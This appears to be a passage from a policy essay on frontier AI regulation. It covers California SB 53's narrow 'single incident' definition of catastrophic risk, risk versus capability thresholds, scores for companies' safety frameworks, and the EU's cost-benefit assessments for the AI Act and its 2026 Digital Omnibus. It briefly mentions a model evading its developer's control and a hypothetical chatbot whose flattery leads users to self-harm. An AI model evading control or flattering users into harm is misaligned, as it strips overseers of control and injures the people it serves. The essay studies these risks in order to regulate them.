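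The Office has a clear case against a company that breaks its own limit, but even with more staff it would find it much harder to challenge one that sets a generous limit and stays within it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against, since developers largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that developers are hard to compare on biological risk because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ so much.

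### California's single incident

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, also relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves, but its definition of harm is narrower. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

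- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A diffuse loss can be much larger than this and still fall outside the definition, as three invented cases illustrate.

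| Case | Total harm | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent, and one attack kills 60 people | 60 deaths | Yes |
| A chatbot's flattery leads one in a million of its 500 million users to injure themselves seriously | 500 serious injuries | No. There is no single incident, and flattery is not on the list |
| A model acting alone cheats two million people out of $1,000 each | $2 billion | Not if each theft is a separate incident |

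An earlier version of the bill would have covered the fraud more clearly. It set the threshold at more than 100 people or $1 billion, but counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Legislators later widened the definition by lowering the victim threshold, but removed the words that covered harm built up over many acts.

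One reason for a narrow definition is that the legislature wanted to address the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. Another is that injured users can still sue, as families have done with OpenAI. But the definition determines what a company's framework and published risk summaries must cover, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 and publish nothing about the 500 injuries.

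The law is stricter in one respect than OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with rival models. It excludes risks from information only if people can already get that information in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its model's dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives the same ones.

California's SB 53 doesn't limit how much risk a developer may accept. The legislature says in its findings that policy should balance benefits against risks and that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but the law's duties concern openness and consistency. A large developer must publish its framework, with thresholds it sets itself, and follow it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

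### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Regulators in older industries often say how much risk is too much, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how to do the same for AI. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. A capability threshold describes an ability, such as guiding a novice through the production of a known pathogen, that would make a model too dangerous without further safeguards. Thresholds for computing power, like the one in the AI Act, are cruder still, and Koessler and colleagues would use them only to pick out models that need a closer look.

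American aviation has a risk threshold of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two figures, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Some limits also depend on who is exposed. For example, American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits where there are schools, hospitals or prisons.

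Companies in these industries usually estimate a risk and compare it directly with the limit. American nuclear regulators also use limits indirectly, to work out which safety measures are adequate. Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend this indirect use for AI.

Suppose a regulator lets a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic. Analysts estimate that 1,000 people want to cause one and that, without AI, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of succeeding in a given year. The existing risk is then about 1 in 10,000 a year, so the model can at most double each person's chance. The developer can turn this limit into a capability threshold by finding the test score at which novices become twice as likely to succeed. If safeguards keep nine in ten of these people from getting any help, the developer could accept a model that makes the rest eleven times as likely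 to succeed. But if 10,000 people want to cause an epidemic, a model without safeguards can raise each person's chance by at most 10%.

Developers prefer capability thresholds mainly because nobody knows whether the right number is 1,000 or 10,000. They can test what a model does, but Koessler and colleagues call risk estimates "still highly unreliable". The researchers therefore advise companies to rely mostly on capability thresholds for now, and to use risk thresholds as one consideration when setting the capability thresholds.

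At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and they could express these as model capabilities. But a developer can't use a capability threshold to show that the remaining risk is acceptable unless it is based on a risk threshold. A capability threshold also stays the same when the risk changes, so a model that was safe enough with a thousand vetted users could remain below it even if the model is no longer safe enough with a hundred million anonymous ones.

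### How the companies' frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the safety frameworks of twelve companies, based on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

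| Part of the framework | Median | Best attainable by copying peers |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, for instance by appointing a senior risk officer, as Anthropic has. Copying would help least with analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting acceptance criteria. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers nobody had yet identified.

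These scores measure documents rather than conduct, so they would underrate a careful company that writes little down and overrate one that ignores a well-written framework. The scoring involved judgement, and the criteria follow an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study. The results predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. SB 53 could give companies another reason to be vague. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, so setting a precise limit creates a legal risk that the company can avoid by using a phrase like "as appropriate".

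### Whether a fixed limit is better than a balance

A company can set a risk limit before it knows how much a particular model might earn. Koessler and colleagues think this helps prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and makes it more likely that someone acts on assessment results. When Anthropic raised its risk ratings in August 2026, a written limit would have let outsiders see whether the higher ratings exceeded it.

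However, the bias may move into the risk estimates instead. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A developer whose model is slightly over the threshold will be tempted to recheck only the assumptions that made the risk look high.

A limit on harm also doesn't account for the benefits of each release. Suppose the limit is 10 units of expected harm. A novelty chatbot that does 9 units of harm and 2 of good would be acceptable, while a medical model that does 11 units of harm and 500 of good would not. Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when choosing the limit. Weighing benefits at that stage avoids the pressure of a launch, but no single limit could allow the medical model and rule out the chatbot.

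British nuclear regulation avoids the first of these mistakes by combining a limit with a duty to keep reducing risk below it. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to show that a model is under the limit, and then that no more cautious form of release would do nearly as much good with less harm. The Code contains only the first requirement. The chatbot would probably fail the second. The medical model would have to wait for better safeguards, which is a real drawback, but those safeguards would need to remove only one unit of harm.

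Developers can also change their limits, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its thresholds for biological weapons and automated research. A signatory to the Code must record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the change, but the public may see only a summary. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Both rules make changes easier to notice, but a company could still raise a limit shortly before a model would have crossed it.

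This is one reason it matters who sets the limit. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. A developer could not change a regulator's limit on its own, but the regulator would need enough expertise and access to check the risk estimates that the developer compared with that limit.

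## The EU's impact assessments for the AI Act and its 2026 amendment

Regulators also have to weigh benefits against harms, because a rule can impose costs that exceed its benefits or keep a useful product off the market. Before the European Commission proposes an important law, its officials usually write an impact assessment, which compares the expected costs and benefits of the law and its alternatives. They wrote one for the AI Act in 2021, but not for the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone part of the Act.

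### From a problem to a preferred option

An impact assessment starts with a problem, such as software that discriminates against job applicants, and the reasons for the EU to act on it. Officials then describe the baseline, which is what would probably happen without a new law. They compare every option with the baseline, so they should not count the effects of anything companies would have done anyway. If most companies already test their software for bias, a rule requiring such tests adds little cost but protects few additional people. After estimating the effects of each option, the officials recommend one. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an independent body within the Commission, reviews every draft, according to the European Commission's *What it does*.

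The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) assumes as its baseline that voluntary codes of ethics and reviews of product safety law would continue while the risks to safety and rights grew. It cites forecasts that the European AI market would be worth €32–66 billion in 2025, but says these might be too optimistic without regulation. In 2020, after complaints of discrimination, IBM stopped selling facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of it to the police. A law that made people trust AI could therefore increase companies' sales as well as their costs.

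The officials compared five options. "High-risk" systems include some that affect people's rights, such as recruitment software, and some that keep a product safe.

| Option | Cost of complying in 2025, at most | Cost of outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A voluntary label | €0–3 billion, depending on uptake | None |
| 2. Separate rules for particular sectors | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. One law for high-risk systems | €100–500 million | About €100 million |
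| 3+. The same law, with voluntary codes for other systems | €100–500 million, or up to €3 billion with the codes | Slightly over €100 million |
| 4. One law for all AI systems | About €3 billion | €1–3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+. It used plus signs to rate how well each option would meet its objectives, and also judged the options' efficiency, which it defined as the ratio of costs to benefits. It could not calculate that ratio because it had no total for the benefits. It could still reject option 4 without that total, because the option would cost at least €3.4 billion a year more than option 3 and mostly cover systems that pose little risk. That reasoning is sound if the list of high-risk systems includes the dangerous ones. But legislators had not yet settled the list, and the officials assumed that it would cover 5–15% of all systems.

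### Costs in euros, benefits in words

The officials estimated the cost of complying from the hours each task would take. For one high-risk system, they calculated €2,763 for work on data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for information for users, nearly €11,000 in total. Companies would do some of this work anyway, so the officials reduced the figure to €6,000–7,000, which they compared with an average development cost of €170,000. An outside check, compulsory only for some systems, would add €3,000–7,500.

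The European Commission called its totals a theoretical maximum because they assume that every company has to take every measure. However, the totals leave out human oversight, which the Commission expected to cost a system's user €5,000–8,000 a year. €65 billion would pay for about 380,000 systems at €170,000 each, of which 19,000–57,000 would be high-risk. If each high-risk system had one user, oversight would add €96–459 million a year, roughly doubling the cost of complying. This estimate includes some users who would have supervised their systems anyway, but it leaves out the additional users that many systems have.

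The officials listed four benefits and gave a figure for none of them. They described the two benefits to businesses, greater trust and wider use of AI, as "not directly quantifiable", meaning that they could be calculated with much more data. They described the two benefits to citizens, fewer risks to safety and rights and more beneficial applications, as "not quantifiable", meaning that a calculation was impossible. A footnote does cite a study of commercial gains, which estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to economic output by 2030, but the officials gave no comparable figure for harm avoided.

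The Commission gave weight to these benefits even though it had no figure for them. It considered recruitment software that would be profitable only if the provider did not have to stop it discriminating against women, and concluded that the right not to suffer discrimination should prevail over the lost business. This reasoning is close to Anne Peters's view that rights deserve special protection, and it prevailed in 2021, when the Commission proposed binding rules that could cost companies €600 million a year. But officials can't use this reasoning to decide how far protection should go. If the law covered 20% of systems instead of 15%, they could estimate the additional cost but not the additional protection.

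### What the board objected to

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) rejected the first draft of the AI Act's impact assessment in December 2020. It said officials had concentrated on the legal form of the options and said too little about their content. It wanted them to justify the four practices they proposed to ban and the list of high-risk systems, and to explain how anyone could reliably identify a high risk when AI systems are complex and unpredictable. It also asked whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market, whether companies would develop some high-risk systems outside Europe, and what would count as success.

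The board approved a revised draft in March 2021 but still had doubts about the costs. Officials had neither justified their figures nor given sources for them, which made it hard to judge the burden on small companies. The board reprinted the table that gives no number for any benefit, and did not ask for better estimates. Its review therefore improved the analysis of costs more than the analysis of benefits, although its questions about the high-risk list concerned harm.

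### Rules added after the assessment

The 2021 assessment covers AI systems that companies certify for a specific purpose. The AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models came later, and legislators were still negotiating them in December 2023. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of what these duties would cost or how much harm they would prevent.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) acknowledges that legislators added duties that the first assessment had not covered. Its main example is AI literacy, which requires companies to make sure that their staff know enough about AI. The document gives no estimate for the rules on general-purpose models. The 2021 figures can't substitute for one, because a frontier model costs far more than €170,000 to develop and has uses that no developer can list. The part of the Act most relevant to catastrophic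 risk therefore became law without the comparison that the Commission had made for recruitment software.

### The savings from the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. By late 2025, the technical standards setting out how companies could comply were behind schedule, and several governments had not appointed regulators. The Commission responded with the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, which postponed the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

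The European Commission's proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), puts the savings at €297.2–433.2 million a year. The accompanying staff document gives the calculations.

| Proposed change | Claimed saving per year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure AI literacy | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 |
| Postpone the high-risk rules | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
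| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | €3.7 million | 62 fewer officials |
| Simplify paperwork for mid-sized companies | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
| End registration for some exempt systems | €0.15 million | 1,485 companies × €100 |

AI literacy accounts for between half and three quarters of the total, based on an assumed cost of €1,000 per company. In a survey, 36% of companies put the cost at up to €10,000 a year. Officials chose a much lower figure because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many firms train their staff anyway. This seems sensible, but a different round number would have changed the total by hundreds of millions of euros.

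The estimate of the saving from postponement uses the same survey, which 44 companies answered. Officials asked how much more the high-risk rules would cost without standards. Of the companies that answered this question, 20% expected an increase of over 80%, 13.33% expected 50–80%, and 26.67% expected 20–50%. The rest could not say. Since only 44 companies took the survey, these percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 answered the question, so at most 18 gave an estimate.

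The European Commission calculated an average increase of 34% from these answers. Using 80% for the top group, the midpoints for the other two, and zero for everyone who could not say gives exactly that figure. If those who could not say were left out, the average would be 57% and the saving €113–340 million a year, so the Commission may have underestimated how much postponement would save companies. But it also listed this saving as recurring, although it lasts only until the standards are ready. The calculation also starts from the 2021 cost estimates, which the board had found hard to check.

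### How officials treated the harm from delay

In 2021, the Commission put figures on companies' expenses but not on the benefit of protecting rights. In 2025, it counted those expenses as savings, again with figures, but did not quantify the harm of losing some of that protection for a year or more. The same method now favoured relaxing the rules.

European Commission staff wrote that postponement could delay the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, and weighed this against the risk that rules without standards would be unworkable or extremely costly. They concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". They expected no change in safety because the Act's requirements would stay the same, but this overlooks that the requirements protect nobody until they apply. In its proposal, the Commission applied the same reasoning to fundamental rights and did not mention the delay in benefits that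 its staff had acknowledged.

The argument for postponement is still serious. If companies don't know how to comply, some will withdraw useful products and others will buy expensive legal advice that makes nobody safer, so a year's delay may reduce protection less than it seems. Consumer groups replied that postponement would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) adds that companies already prepared for the original date might have to pay to adapt again. The savings table includes none of these effects.

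The think tank makes a similar objection to the smallest item. Ending registration saves €148,500 a year across the EU, but the register would have shown regulators and the public which companies had declared their own systems exempt. If not having it led to three extra investigations costing €50,000 each, the saving would be gone.

### Why there was no full assessment

The Commission said it did not prepare an impact assessment because the amendments were "technical in nature" and left no meaningful options to compare. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that the Commission's own guidance requires an impact assessment whenever it has a choice between alternative policies. The Commission had such a choice over when the rules should start. It proposed to tie the start date to the availability of standards, with a final deadline. One technology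 industry group wanted fixed dates, telecommunications companies wanted a full year after the standards were ready, and many civil society groups wanted no delay. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that the Commission could at least have compared its proposal with leaving the Act unchanged.

Lack of time would have been a better reason for not doing a full assessment. The board's two reviews of the 2021 assessment took four months from the first submission, and in November 2025 the rules were due to apply in less than nine months. A full assessment might have delayed the amendment until after the date it was meant to change. But a short comparison of two or three possible delays, with a rough estimate of the number of people affected, would have taken much less time.

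The Commission had skipped impact assessments before. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, examined three other proposals that the Commission had treated as urgent, including an earlier omnibus on sustainability. According to The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*, she found that the Commission had not sufficiently justified the urgency to the public or documented its departures from its own rules, and that these failings together amounted to maladministration. The European Ombudsman (2026) later welcomed an "overall constructive reply" in which the Commission accepted that it should record and explain such exceptions.

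Legislators can also add protections without an assessment. The final amendment bans "nudifier" tools, which produce fake sexual images of real people. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* reports that the ban was not in the Commission's proposal, and that Parliament and governments added it after the chatbot Grok had generated sexual deepfakes in millions of cases. The harm was diffuse and had no monetary estimate. Legislators still acted quickly, probably because the images were shocking and easy to trace to a product, unlike the effects of a recruitment system that quietly ranks women lower.

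### Which way forecasts tend to err

People who suspect that officials exaggerate the cost of regulation often cite a study by the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000). It compared forecasts with later evidence for 28 rules, most of them American, and found that regulators had overestimated total costs more often than they had underestimated them. Unexpected inventions had made some rules cheaper to follow.

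However, errors in the estimated cost per unit of improvement, such as a tonne of pollution avoided, were more evenly split between too high and too low. Total costs were often lower than estimated because a rule affected fewer companies than expected or some companies didn't comply, and in those cases the benefits were probably lower too. A 2005 review by the White House budget office found that US agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, and benefits more often. Later case studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency suggested that costs tended to be overestimated, but they covered too few rules to be conclusive.

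So this research doesn't justify halving every cost estimate while leaving the benefit estimates unchanged. It also mostly covers environmental and workplace rules, where researchers can count the filters that companies installed. In the Council of the European Union's text of the amendment, legislators already say that late standards have made the AI Act's burden heavier than expected. This suggests that the 2021 forecast was too low, but most of the Act's duties had not yet taken effect in 2025, and the Commission said it had no reliable figures for their actual cost.

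Under American guidance from 2003, officials should describe benefits that lack a price and, where possible, calculate how large they would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. President Trump's January 2025 order on deregulation restored this guidance, which a 2023 version had replaced, but also gave agencies a budget for the costs of their rules. They can stay within the budget by repealing old rules. Agencies may still calculate benefits, but these don't count towards the budget, so a rule that costs $500 million and prevents $5 billion of harm uses as much of it as one that costs the same and prevents nothing.

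### Working backwards from the cost

The calculation that the American guidance recommends is called a break-even analysis. Instead of estimating a benefit that nobody can measure, the analyst asks how large it must be to equal the cost. If a rule costs *C* a year and might prevent a catastrophe that would do damage *D*, it pays for itself when it reduces the annual chance of that catastrophe by at least

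*C* ÷ *D*.

To break even, a rule that costs €500 million a year has to reduce the annual probability of a €10 trillion catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points, which means preventing one such catastrophe every 20,000 years on average. The €500 million would cover fifteen developers each spending about €33 million a year on safety.

That reduction is small in absolute terms, but whether it is achievable depends on how large the risk was to begin with. The table uses the probabilities from Anthropic's estimate for a novel biological weapon, converted to annual figures, and keeps the damage at €10 trillion.

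| Annual chance without the rule | Share of the risk that the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (high end) | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 (arithmetic mean of the ends) | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 (geometric mean of the ends) | 50% |
| 1 in 200,000 (low end) | More than all of it |

At the high end, a modest improvement in safety would justify the rule, but at the low end even a perfect rule would cost ten times as much as it saved. The result depends just as much on the size of the damage. If the damage came to €160 trillion, roughly ten times what COVID-19 cost the United States, the rule would break even at the low end by removing about 63% of the risk. Officials should therefore publish the result for several sizes of catastrophe.

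Preventing small harms to many people can justify the same rule. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so €500 million a year is €1.11 per person. If the rule spared the average person that much harm from manipulation or unfair decisions each year, it would be justified even if it prevented no catastrophe. If it spared them half that amount, the necessary reduction in the chance of catastrophe would also fall by half, to 0.0025 percentage points. A government that counts only one kind of harm may therefore reject a rule that both kinds together would justify.

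The arithmetic can't show that a rule reduces the risk. A developer might spend its €33 million on documents that nobody reads, like those in the Nimrod's safety case. As with safety cases, officials would have to judge the rule by intermediate results, such as whether outside testers find fewer ways around a model's filters.

They would also have to decide which costs and damages to count. If the rule delayed useful products worth €1.5 billion a year, its total cost would be €2 billion, and the necessary reduction would be four times as large. If the EU bore a fifth of the losses from a worldwide catastrophe and counted only those, the reduction would have to be five times as large. There is a good case for counting everyone's losses, but whether European companies and customers should pay to protect people elsewhere is a political choice.

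The Commission could have applied the same method to the Digital Omnibus. It estimates that postponing the high-risk rules saves companies €68–204 million a year. Suppose that an unfair decision by a high-risk system, such as a wrongly rejected job application, costs the person €5,000. Postponement then does more harm than good if the rules would have prevented more than 13,600 such decisions a year at the low estimate of savings, or 40,800 at the high one. This is equivalent to one decision for every 33,000 or 11,000 EU inhabitants, respectively. Nobody knows whether the true number is higher, but officials could have made a rough estimate from the records of equality bodies and employers, and critics could then have disputed it.
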